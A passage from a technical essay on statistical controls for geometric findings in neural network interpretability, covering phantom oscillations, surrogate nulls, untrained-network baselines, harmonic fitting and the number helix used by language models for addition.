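Maxwell Shinn named such patterns "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper on neuroscience data. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that signals which vary smoothly or are shifted copies of each other produce oscillating components. They add that very different datasets can yield similar components. In economics, Onatski and Wang (2021) show in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in drifting data that have no common factors. A small number of dominant components is therefore also weak evidence of a simple underlying code.

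In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) considered whether phantom oscillations could explain a helix they had found. They trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and the embeddings of the proton numbers formed a helix in the leading components. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. The networks' leading components instead showed features such as a split between even and odd numbers. That split has a period of 2, the shortest possible for whole numbers, so smoothness would place it in the last components.

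Kitouni and colleagues also found that a few components preserved most of the networks' accuracy. This shows that those components matter for the output, but not that they form a helix, because a network could also rely on some other smooth curve.

### Circles from word statistics

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) apply the same mathematics to language. They start with word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves that rate roughly the same.

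Earlier research had shown that such models learn the leading eigenvectors of a table of these relative rates. Because of translation symmetry, those eigenvectors are waves. For months, which wrap around, the theory predicts a closed loop whose components complete whole numbers of cycles in a year. For historical years, it predicts an open curve with frequencies that are not whole multiples of each other. If the relative rate falls exponentially with distance, a wave with frequency k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where σ sets how far the similarity extends. Slow waves therefore have the largest amplitudes, so two-dimensional plots show circles and smooth arcs, while further components add ripples.

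The predicted curves closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year from such a curve. The probe adds up the available waves to approximate a straight line, and each faster wave makes the approximation more precise.

Karkada and colleagues then removed from the Wikipedia table every entry for a pair of months. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary, the months still lay around a circle in the right order. The researchers left out May because it is also a verb. Other seasonal words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

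One interpretation of this result is that the circle of months is an artefact. Any twelve items whose similarity falls off with distance around a cycle would give a similar picture, so the circle adds little to the observation that neighbouring months are similar. Another interpretation is that the circle is real and the theory explains its origin. The distances between centroids are a property of the activations, not a product of PCA, and a circle summarises them correctly when they depend only on how many months apart the centroids are.

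Under both readings, the centroids lie around a circle, and the derivation supports this. But it weakens the inference from that circle to a special mechanism for cyclic time, because the circle can be predicted from word statistics alone.

For numbers, the theory can separate the effect of a smooth decline in similarity from that of periodic structure. If similarity falls off exponentially with distance, slower waves always explain more variance, so a strong pair of waves with period 10 must have another source. For instance, numbers that share a last digit might be more similar than their distance implies. A useful control therefore keeps the smooth decline in similarity and removes any periodic structure.

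### Building a smoother null

The general method comes from time-series analysis, where researchers compare real data with artificial data called surrogates. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), a study of text embeddings, explains that each surrogate preserves chosen properties of the original sequence and randomises everything else. If a statistic differs between the original and its surrogates, the preserved properties cannot fully explain the original's value.

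Many surrogates preserve autocorrelation, the correlation between a sequence and a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps. For fitted shapes, the sequence runs over the values in order, such as 0 to 99:

| Control | Procedure | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Random smooth data | Generate sequences in which neighbours are as similar as in the real data | Time-series analysis and brain imaging |
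| Randomised phases | Split each sequence into sine waves, keep their sizes and shift each wave at random | Time-series analysis and brain imaging |
| Circular shift | Slide the activations along the labels, moving the end back to the start | Neuroscience |
| Averaged similarities | Replace each similarity with the average for all pairs equally far apart | Language models, applied to token positions |
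| Unpredicted periods | Fit circles at periods that the hypothesis does not favour | Spectral analysis |
| Smooth curve without a period | Fit a polynomial with as many terms as the shape | Ordinary curve fitting |

#### Random smooth activations and targets

A simple rule for generating smooth activations is x̃(v + 1) = a·x̃(v) + a random step, where a is between 0 and 1. Because the rule has a single positive coefficient, the slowest waves are always the largest and no faster period stands out. A researcher would estimate a from the similarity between real activations for neighbouring values, generate many sequences, and fit the same shape to each. If the encoding R² for the real activations exceeds nearly all those for the generated sequences, smoothness of this kind doesn't explain the fit.

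*Precision dynamical mapping using topological data analysis reveals a hub-like transition state* uses a richer version of this control for brain imaging, with a matrix that links every brain region at one time step to every region at the next. In a language model with 4,096 dimensions, such a matrix would have almost 17 million entries, far too many to estimate from the 99 steps between 0 and 99. A full matrix can also rotate the activations at each step, which would make the null data periodic.

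The alternative is to keep the real activations and generate random smooth targets for a decoding probe. Matching the autocorrelation of a circle's coordinates exactly would only produce shifted copies of the same sine waves, so the targets should match a looser property, such as the average similarity between neighbours.

#### Randomised phases and circular shifts

*A generalized scaling law reveals synchrony-driven reorganization of brain dynamics* writes the Fourier transform of a sequence as A(f)·exp(iφ(f)), where A(f) is the amplitude and φ(f) the phase at frequency f. Keeping A(f), replacing φ(f) with random phases, and transforming back gives a surrogate sequence with the same autocorrelation. *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* compares using the same random phases for every series, which preserves the covariance between them, with drawing separate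 phases for each, which destroys it.

*Frequency-Resolved Dynamic Functional Connectivity Reveals Scale-Stable Features of Connectivity-States* applies both phase randomisation and an ordinary shuffle to brain recordings. It notes that shuffling introduces high frequencies that were not in the recordings.

Phase randomisation cannot test the encoding R² of a circle that completes a whole number of cycles over the range. That R² is the share of the total variance at the circle's frequency, and the surrogates preserve the variance at every frequency. Every surrogate therefore scores exactly the same as the real data, whether or not the model has a special period-10 code. The method can test claims about how several frequencies line up, for example to form a sharp bend or a cluster.

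A circular shift has the same weakness when a study has only one list of centroids. Moving the labels of 0 to 99 by 13 places rotates each circle, and the regression fits a rotated circle equally well. Circular shifts work when the data contain many separate sequences. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* decodes the phase of a trial from the activity of neurons in mice. For the null, it shifts each trial's activity by a different random amount, with the same shift for all neurons in that trial, then refits the probe, repeating this 500 times per mouse. The probe can outperform this null only if the activity follows the phase consistently across trials.

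#### Surrogates on language models

*Priors in Time* (2025) uses two surrogates for language-model activations. The first shuffles the token positions within each text. The second replaces each entry in the table of similarities between positions with the average for pairs the same distance apart, which keeps the usual decline of similarity with distance but removes anything specific to particular positions.

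These surrogates concern the order of tokens in a text, but the same averaging would also work for numbers or years. It would isolate the part of the geometry that depends only on the distance between values, which Karkada and colleagues' theory covers. Like phase randomisation, it would preserve a real period, because numbers ten apart would keep their average similarity.

#### Unpredicted periods and smooth curves

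Fitting circles at other periods directly tests a claim about one period. On the random walk, circles that complete 9, 10 and 11 cycles between 0 and 99 have encoding R² values of 0.008, 0.006 and 0.005. With a period-10 code, the R² for 10 cycles should be clearly higher than for 9 or 11, instead of following this smooth decline. The test has little power for weekdays, because seven equally spaced points allow only three distinct frequencies, and smoothness already favours the slowest.

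Period 100 is the slowest full cycle in the range, so a helix with that period is better compared with a smooth curve that has no period. On the random walk, a cubic polynomial has an R² of 0.81 and a single helix of period 100 has an R² of 0.82, each using three functions. A helix that fits only slightly better than a cubic is therefore not evidence of a period. Bayesian comparisons of shapes can also include a cubic as a candidate.

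### Untrained networks

A shape can pass all these controls and still come from the input. For example, if a tokenizer splits 42 into the digits 4 and 2, and an untrained network adds random vectors for the two digits, a period-10 circle (10 cycles) has an encoding R² of 0.11, while circles with 9 or 11 cycles have about 0.001. The peak is real, but it exists only because numbers such as 42 and 52 share a token. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would reveal this.

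*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found voxels, small volumes of the scan, that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. The paper defines a dead salmon in AI as an analysis that still returns an explanation when run on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

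Its proposed test resembles a permutation test, with randomised networks instead of shuffled labels:

1. Run the full analysis on the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomise the network's weights, run the same analysis, and record the new score.
3. Repeat the second step B times and calculate the p-value with the same formula as for shuffled labels.

The test is valid for any B, and 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The paper applies it with B = 100 to linear probes on BERT, an older language model. At every layer, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token embeddings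 and survives random layers.

The paper also revisits Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world, using the small model Pythia 160M. The null keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave a held-out R² of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude, so much of the geographic information the probe recovers is already in the embeddings of the place names. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38. The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, yet by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the randomised scores. A modest improvement can be highly significant when the randomised networks' scores vary so little.

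What is randomised determines what the test can show. If each number is a single token, a fully untrained network gives it an unrelated random vector, so this null is ordinary noise and doesn't control for smoothness. Keeping the trained embeddings preserves any similarity between them. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but ordinary least squares and ridge regression give the same predictions after a rotation, so this null cannot test a fitted shape.

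### Simple input statistics

Sometimes a few plain facts about the input predict the target as well as an untrained network does. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran Qwen3 32B as a customer-service agent that looks up and changes orders by calling software tools. Their probe predicted whether the output of one call supplied an input to a later call. They had 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations, and tested the probe only on conversations outside its training set. The score is the probability that a real dependency ranks above a pair without one, so chance is 0.5:

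| Input to the probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.869 |
| Trained network, shuffled labels (average of 500) | 0.491 |
| Untrained network | 0.755 |
| Position of the two calls | 0.792 |
| Untrained network and position | 0.738 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |

The trained network's advantage is 0.378 over shuffled labels. It shrinks to 0.077 over five numbers that describe where the two calls come in the conversation, and to 0.039 over the combination of position, tool names and overlapping text. The untrained network also passed its own shuffled-label control, by 0.159. It was near chance at its embedding layer, and Sun and Kazakov attribute its success at later layers to position information that passes through the random layers.

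They estimate the contribution of training at 0.131, the gap between the trained and untrained networks when both probes also receive the positions. This estimate is too high because adding the untrained activations lowers the score from position alone. The trained network's advantage over position alone is a safer estimate, and it grew to 0.289 under a stricter definition of a dependency that did not rely on matching pieces of text.

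The equivalent check for a fitted shape is to predict its coordinates on held-out values from simple properties, such as a number's digits, its length in tokens and its frequency in text. Only the probe's improvement over that prediction can count as evidence that the network adds something to its input.

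## Adding harmonics, and the number helix as a test case

If a circle fits the centroids badly, adding a harmonic will improve the fit. This happens with almost any arrangement of centroids, because sines and cosines at enough frequencies can reproduce every arrangement exactly.

### A complete set of waves

At n equally spaced values on a cycle, a wave that goes round n − k times matches one that goes round k times, apart from the sign of the sine, so only frequencies up to n/2 are distinct. If n is odd, this leaves (n − 1)/2 sine and cosine pairs, which together with the constant make n functions. If n is even, there are n/2 − 1 pairs, the constant, and one function that alternates between 1 and −1, which also makes n. These functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two sums to zero over the n values. Because there are n of them, any n numbers can be written as a weighted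 sum of them.

For example, suppose one dimension of the activations is 8 for spring, 1 for summer, 2 for autumn and 5 for winter. The mean is 4. The cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) gets a weight of 3, the sine (0, 1, 0, −1) a weight of −2, and the alternating function (1, −1, 1, −1) a weight of 1. Spring is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, summer is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the other two seasons also match exactly. The circle alone explains 26/30 of the variance, or 0.87, and the alternating function explains the rest. Every other dimension has its own weights on the same three functions, so these functions can fit any activations for the four seasons with an encoding R² of 1.

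The functions are orthogonal, so adding a harmonic doesn't change the weights of the others. It raises R² by exactly the share of the variance at the new harmonic's frequency, which is zero only if no dimension of the centroids varies at that frequency.

Seven weekdays allow only three frequencies, and isotropic noise puts a third of its variance in each. The second and third harmonics are also circles, but each has the days in a different order. The order is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday for the second harmonic, and Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday for the third. A calendar circle with one added harmonic therefore combines two of the 360 possible circular orders of the week, and one with both harmonics can fit any arrangement of the seven days.

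### Six functions for ten digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, fitted waves to the digits 0 to 9 in a small transformer that multiplies two four-digit numbers. They trained it with written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed. The model reached 100% accuracy, while one trained without the steps got about 1% of the products right.

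For ten digits, the complete basis has a constant, four pairs and the alternating function, which here separates even from odd digits. Bai and colleagues used six of these ten functions: the constant, the pairs with periods 10 and 5, and the alternating function, whose period is 2. Five of the six are not constant, so they would explain 5/9 of isotropic noise, or 0.56, on average. The fits were considerably better than that:

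| Fitted object | Median R², six functions | Median R², all ten functions |
|---|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 0.84 | 1 |
| Output weights of the last feed-forward network | 0.95 | 1 |
| Final hidden layer | 0.99 | 1 |

The last column carries no information because ten functions fit any ten numbers exactly. (The paper calls this basis eight-dimensional, but adding two pairs to six functions makes ten.)

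In the first row, each R² describes one embedding dimension across the ten digits. On noise, about one dimension in ten would reach 0.84, but the median over many independent dimensions would stay near 0.56. A median of 0.84 is therefore well above the baseline.

The other two rows need a higher baseline. Bai and colleagues multiplied the weights and hidden states by the digit embeddings before fitting them, which gave each vector one number per digit. A random vector multiplied by the same embeddings would show their wave pattern too, and the expected share of its variance in the six functions would equal the share for the embeddings themselves. The scores of 0.95 and 0.99 should therefore be compared with the scores of random vectors multiplied in the same way.

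A plot of the final hidden layer gives separate evidence, with the digits forming a pentagonal prism in the first three principal components. The first component separates even from odd digits, and the other two contain the pair with period 5. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, with digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, at corresponding corners. PCA chose these directions without using the digit labels, and the same plot for the unsuccessful model shows no obvious pattern. Smoothness can't explain the prism, since it would put the split between even and odd digits in the last component instead of the first.

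### When to stop adding harmonics

The fitted R² can only rise as harmonics are added, so a stopping rule has to use something else. Predicting left-out values is the most direct option, and for an encoding regression on equally spaced values it doesn't require refitting. In least squares, the error at a left-out point equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h is the weight of the point's own activation in its fitted value. When the shape consists of complete pairs, h is (p + 1)/n for every value, with p the number of non-constant functions, so

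held-out R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n/(n − 1 − p))².

A second rule measures the gain over the noise baseline p/(n − 1), as a share of the largest possible gain. Statisticians call this the adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − 1 − p).

The earlier example of smoothly varying weekdays, in which similarity halves with each day of distance, gives these results:

| Harmonics | R² | Noise baseline | Adjusted R² | Held-out R² |
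|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.21 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | −1.05 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

The circle predicts a left-out day slightly better than the mean of the other six. Adding the second harmonic makes the prediction much worse, although the adjusted R² rises. The harmonic is present in this example, but six days are too few to estimate its weights. A harmonic that worsens the prediction of left-out days may therefore still be part of the geometry.

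For ten digits and five functions, the held-out formula multiplies the unexplained share by (10/4)², or 6.25. The median fit to the digit embeddings then falls from 0.84 to 0.00, so in a typical dimension the fit predicts a left-out digit no better than the overall mean does. The fit to the final hidden layer is still 0.94.

Information criteria charge for each additional weight. If the errors are equally large in every dimension, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), per dimension and up to a constant, is

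n ln(1 − R²) + p ln n,

and lower is better. It approximates the evidence in Bayesian model comparison. The Akaike criterion with a correction for small samples (AICc) replaces the second term with 2n(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) when there are many dimensions. For all of these rules, one can calculate how much of the variance still unexplained the next pair has to capture:

| Next pair | Adjusted R² (average on noise) | Held-out R² | BIC | AICc |
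|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, second harmonic | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Months, second harmonic | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 100 numbers, fifth pair | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.048 |

For weekdays, selection by BIC would include a harmonic that does no better than noise. It would also always lead to the complete basis, because that basis leaves zero unexplained variance, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. AICc and the held-out score are safer with so few values, and in practice they rarely support more than one harmonic for seven days.

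In all these formulas, n is the number of distinct values. If a researcher instead used the number of prompts, say 700 for weekdays, BIC would accept any pair that captured at least 1.9% of the remaining variance.

A shape with p functions can explain at most as much variance as the first p principal components, but coming close to that limit means little when the limit is low. On pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the number helix explains about 0.08 of the variance and the first eight principal components only about 0.10. The comparison with principal components is useful alongside the noise baseline because it shows whether a different set of p functions could do much better.

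### Bends in one loop and separate periods

A harmonic that passes these tests may only describe how a single loop bends. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) describes representations of months and weekdays that form circles and saddle-shaped surfaces ("Pringles"), and derives both shapes from the waves of a cycle. Suppose a month at angle θ has coordinates x = cos θ, y = sin θ and z = cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, the months satisfy z = x² − y², the equation of a saddle, so the second harmonic bends the loop without adding a second cyclic quantity.

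In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the waves that make up a smooth loop or curve get weaker as their frequency rises. A wave with a separate period should be stronger than this decline would suggest. The earlier test checks for this by comparing the wave that completes 10 cycles between 0 and 99 with those that complete 9 and 11.

Whether a period counts as separate also depends on which curve we compare it with. Periods of 10, 5 and 2 are separate from the slow curve of number size, but they are all harmonics of one loop through the ten last digits. *Convergent Evolution* proves that the total power at the harmonics of period 10 is proportional to the variance between the average vectors for the ten last digits. Any difference between these averages therefore produces power at one or more of the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2.

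The relative sizes of the components are more informative. If the ten digits had unrelated vectors, each of the four pairs would account for 2/9 of the variance and the alternating function for 1/9. If the digits formed a smooth loop, most of the variance would be at period 10. In the prism of Bai and colleagues, the leading components have periods 2 and 5, which would not be expected from either arrangement.

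Evidence about how a network produces the waves can also help show whether it represents them separately. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that compute sums. The neurons fall into distinct clusters, each writing to the plane of a different period. If the periods were only bends in one loop, there would be no obvious reason for this division.

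### Ringing in the character count

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example of harmonics that describe bends. Gurnee and colleagues calculated a centroid for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components capture 95% of the variance among the centroids. That figure alone would be weak evidence of a special structure, because the first six components of a long, high-dimensional random walk capture about 91% of its variance.

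The centroids also show what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have negative similarity, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Ringing can arise simply from fitting a sharply bent curve into a few dimensions, so it does not by itself show that the code is periodic.

1. Suppose each point on a circle should resemble only its close neighbours. This requires many dimensions, because a narrow peak of similarity contains many frequencies.
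2. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the waves with the most variance, which are the slow ones, and discards the rest.
3. A truncated sum of waves can't reproduce a narrow peak exactly, so it overshoots on either side.

For example, with a constant and two harmonics of equal strength, the cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5. This is 1 when Δ is zero, 0 at a fifth of a turn, −0.25 at three tenths of a turn, and 0.20 for opposite points. The positive similarity between opposite points does not reflect anything that the values they represent have in common.

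Gurnee and colleagues also produced ringing in a simulation without any waves. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence, and made all other pairs repel. In the language model, the peak of similarity gets narrower and the rings get higher over the first few layers, as the explanation predicts, because a narrower peak has more variance in its higher harmonics.

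They then compared the Fourier components with PCA, which sets the upper limit on variance explained. Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Six Fourier components explained roughly 85% or more of the variance, far above the noise baseline of 6/149, or 4%. They attribute the gap partly to dilation, meaning that larger counts have broader peaks of similarity, so the curve bends more slowly as the count rises, while a sine wave has a constant period.

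With waves, unlike a generic bent curve, a single linear map can move every point along the curve by the same number of steps, by rotating the plane of each harmonic through its own angle. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar, aligning each character count with a slightly larger line width so that the model can detect an approaching line end. This finding supports the wave description more strongly than the share of variance does, because many smooth curves would also come close to the PCA ceiling.

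Using too few harmonics can also mislead. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* trained Llama 3.1 8B to arrange its character counts along an ideal helix with a single period. Patching a cleaned-up helix from the trained model into its activations was not enough to account for the effect of the training.

### How Kantamneni and Tegmark chose and tested the helix

The number helix is fitted with more functions than a simple circle, but also to more values, so its fit is harder to attribute to the probe's flexibility. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on addition. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Each number from 0 to 99 is a single token in all three models. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose feed-forward networks are simpler than Llama's.

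To find candidate periods, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations after the first layer for 360 consecutive numbers. The transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and they write in a blog post that it also had many low-frequency components. They were cautious about the low frequencies and added only the period of 100, because its component was large and people usually write numbers in base ten.

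The peak at period 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark used 361 numbers instead of 360. A likely reason is that a Fourier transform measures only waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the data. A wave of period 2 completes 180.5 cycles in 361 numbers, halfway between two measured frequencies, which lowers its peak to about 64% of its original height and spreads the rest over other frequencies. Waves of periods 5 and 10 complete 72.2 and 36.1 cycles, so their peaks barely change. They kept period 2 because it affected the model's answers in later tests.

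They included a linear term because the first principal component for 0 to 99 is close to a straight line. A line alone would be a poor basis for addition, even if it fit very well. They fitted a line using 50 principal components, with an R² of 0.997, and tried to add numbers by adding their positions along it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. An R² of 0.997 on the numbers 0 to 99 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and the combined error must be less than about half a unit for the sum to be exact.

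They fitted the helix to the activations at the token for a, as described earlier, and mapped the result back from 100 principal components to all 4,096 dimensions. This gives a fitted vector for every number at each layer. To test whether that vector preserves what the model needs for addition, they used activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as 42 + 17 and save the activation at the token for 42.
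2. Run it on a prompt with a different first number, such as 65 + 17, and note the logit, or raw score, that it gives to 59, the answer to the original sum.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activation at 65 with the helix's vector for 42, and measure how much the logit for 59 rises.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums that the model answered correctly. For comparison, they also patched in the complete saved activation, its first nine principal components, a fit with the same periods but no linear term (the circle), and a polynomial with the terms a, a², …, a⁹.

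### The helix against its baselines

The table gives the rise in the logit at the best layer for each method in GPT-J:

| Task | Helix | PCA | Circle | Polynomial | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| Subtraction, a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
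| Multiplication, a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

The helix restores 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. It outperforms PCA even though nine principal components always explain at least as much variance as the helix does, so the helix must contain directions that matter more for computing the sum than their share of the variance would suggest.

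PCA also outperforms the helix on three of the six tasks: rounded division, multiplication by 1.5, and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models may represent numbers with additional structure that the helix does not capture. In rounded division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. The answer there depends mainly on the approximate size of a, which a smooth curve can represent.

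The polynomial is a weak baseline for addition because it can't represent the last digit accurately. A polynomial of degree 9 can turn at most eight times, whereas a wave of period 10 turns about 20 times between 0 and 99. The polynomial's low score therefore shows mainly that the last digit matters. A stronger baseline would keep the linear term and the waves of period 100, but replace the waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 with five randomly chosen functions of the last digit. If this did as well as the helix, the benefit would come from encoding the digit and not from placing it on circles.

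The evidence for a separate linear term is weaker than that for the waves. Removing the linear term lowers the addition score only from 7.21 to 6.83. Over the range 0 to 99, a line and a sine of period 100 share about 61% of their variance, so the period-100 circle already accounts for much of the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted directions for the line and this sine overlap most, while the others are nearly perpendicular.

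For remainders after division by 2, the helix and the circle raise the correct logit by more than the full activation does. The full activation's effect is therefore not an upper limit, and the percentages above are ratios of effects, not shares of the information in the activation.

### Four checks on the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark report several checks against overfitting, which rule out different things.

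In the 80/20 split, the helix and the circle still outperformed PCA on the numbers left out of the fit. Holding out values instead of prompts is the right design, but this fit had little room to overfit because it has only nine weights per dimension for 100 values. A number's own activation therefore contributes only about 9% to its fitted vector. A random split also leaves about eight numbers with each last digit in the training set. The regression could estimate what numbers ending in 3 have in common from 13, 23 and 53, and apply it to 43, whether or not the digits lie on a circle.

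Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix fitted to the numbers in randomised order had no causal effect, and they conclude that the functional form is not overly expressive. That conclusion is correct for the encoding regression, but the control is easy to pass. A shuffled helix explains on average only 8/99 of the variance in any set of centroids, so its vectors for different numbers all lie close to the mean activation and cannot restore a particular answer. Shuffling also destroys the similarity of neighbouring numbers and the grouping by last digit. A more demanding control would keep the tens digit and relabel the last digits consistently, for example by giving every number ending in 3 the place of the corresponding number ending in 7. The helix would then still explain on average 5/9 of the variance between last digits, and any advantage of the true order over this control would be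 evidence for the circles.

In the third check, Kantamneni and Tegmark project the left-out numbers ending in 3 onto a circle of period 100, and they take the result as evidence of a true nonlinear manifold. A smooth curve without a period would also pass, as the random walk showed, and a wave of period 100 carries little information about last digits. The same left-out numbers would be a much harder test of the full helix. No training number would end in 3, so the waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 would have to predict a tenth digit from the other nine. As with Bai and colleagues' digits, the unexplained share of the variance between last digits would grow by a factor of 6.25, so the waves would need to explain more than 84% of that variance for a held-out R² above zero.

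The last concern is that the choice of periods may have inflated some of the scores. For each number of periods from one to four, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried every combination of their four candidates and reported the highest average patching score. Using the same score to choose and to report tends to inflate it. There are four possible helices with one period, six with two, four with three and only one with four, so the inflation can affect the smaller helices but not the full helix, which scored 7.21. Measuring the selected helices on new pairs of prompts would remove the problem.

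The list of candidates is a larger limitation, because the search could only find periods that were on it. When Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 on sums in Llama 3.1 8B, they reliably recovered 20 and 50 as well as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Those probes read the sum at the last token, so they don't show that the same periods are present at the token for a. A simple extension would be to add 20 and 50 to the candidates for a, and keep them only if they improve the prediction of held-out numbers.

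## Fourier peaks, sinusoidal probes and readable remainders

Kantamneni and Tegmark took most of the periods of the number helix from peaks in a Fourier transform. A peak at period 10 shows only that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. The vectors for different digits may still overlap too much for a probe to read a number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. If a probe performs poorly, the information may still be present, and a probe of another form may find it.

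### Spectral power and class means

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many pretrained models. For further evidence, they trained a network on addition with and without pretrained embeddings. The network lacked the high-frequency waves and was less accurate when trained from scratch, but reached perfect accuracy on new sums when it started with pretrained embeddings.

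Fu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Convergent Evolution*, ask what the peaks establish by themselves. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1. Its Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n)·exp(−2πiνn),

which has one complex number per dimension. The spectral power at period T is the total squared length of this vector at the frequencies that repeat every T numbers:

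Φ(T) = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T − 1)/T)‖².

If we put all numbers with the same remainder into one class and T divides N, then Φ(T) is N times the variance between the class means:

1. At frequency ℓ/T, the factor exp(−2πiℓn/T) depends only on the remainder r. Each class has N/T members with mean μ(r), so F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) Σᵣ μ(r)·exp(−2πiℓr/T).
2. A Fourier transform preserves total squared length up to scale. Adding up the squared lengths for ℓ = 0 to T − 1 therefore gives (N/T) Σᵣ ‖μ(r)‖².
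3. The term for ℓ = 0 is N times the squared length of the overall mean μ. Removing it leaves Φ(T) = (N/T) Σᵣ ‖μ(r) − μ‖².

Linear separation therefore requires spectral power. A linear classifier assigns each class a convex region, and a convex region that contains a set of points also contains their average, so perfectly separated classes must have different means.

Fu and colleagues state this part of their theorem more strongly, claiming that no linear probe can beat chance without spectral power. This claim is slightly too strong. If the numbers 0 to 3 have the embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0, the even and odd numbers have the same mean, but a probe that labels everything above 0.5 even and the rest odd gets three out of four right.

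The other part of the theorem is that spectral power is not sufficient. For any amount of power, some embeddings have that much power, yet every linear classifier on them performs close to chance.

### Even and odd numbers on a line

The proof uses embeddings with a single dimension, e(n) = A·r + B·m, where r is the remainder of n after division by T and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n. For example, take the numbers 0 to 9 with T = 2 and A = 4:

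| | B = 0.5 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Odd numbers | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 4, 14, 24, 34, 44 |
| Variance between class means | 4 | 4 |
| Variance within classes | 0.5 | 200 |
| Spectral power at period 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 60% |

The means of the two classes are 4 apart in both columns, so the spectral power is the same. With B = 0.5, a cut at 3 separates the two classes. With B = 10, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut classifies more than six of the ten correctly. For 1,000 numbers, the best accuracy would be 50.1%.

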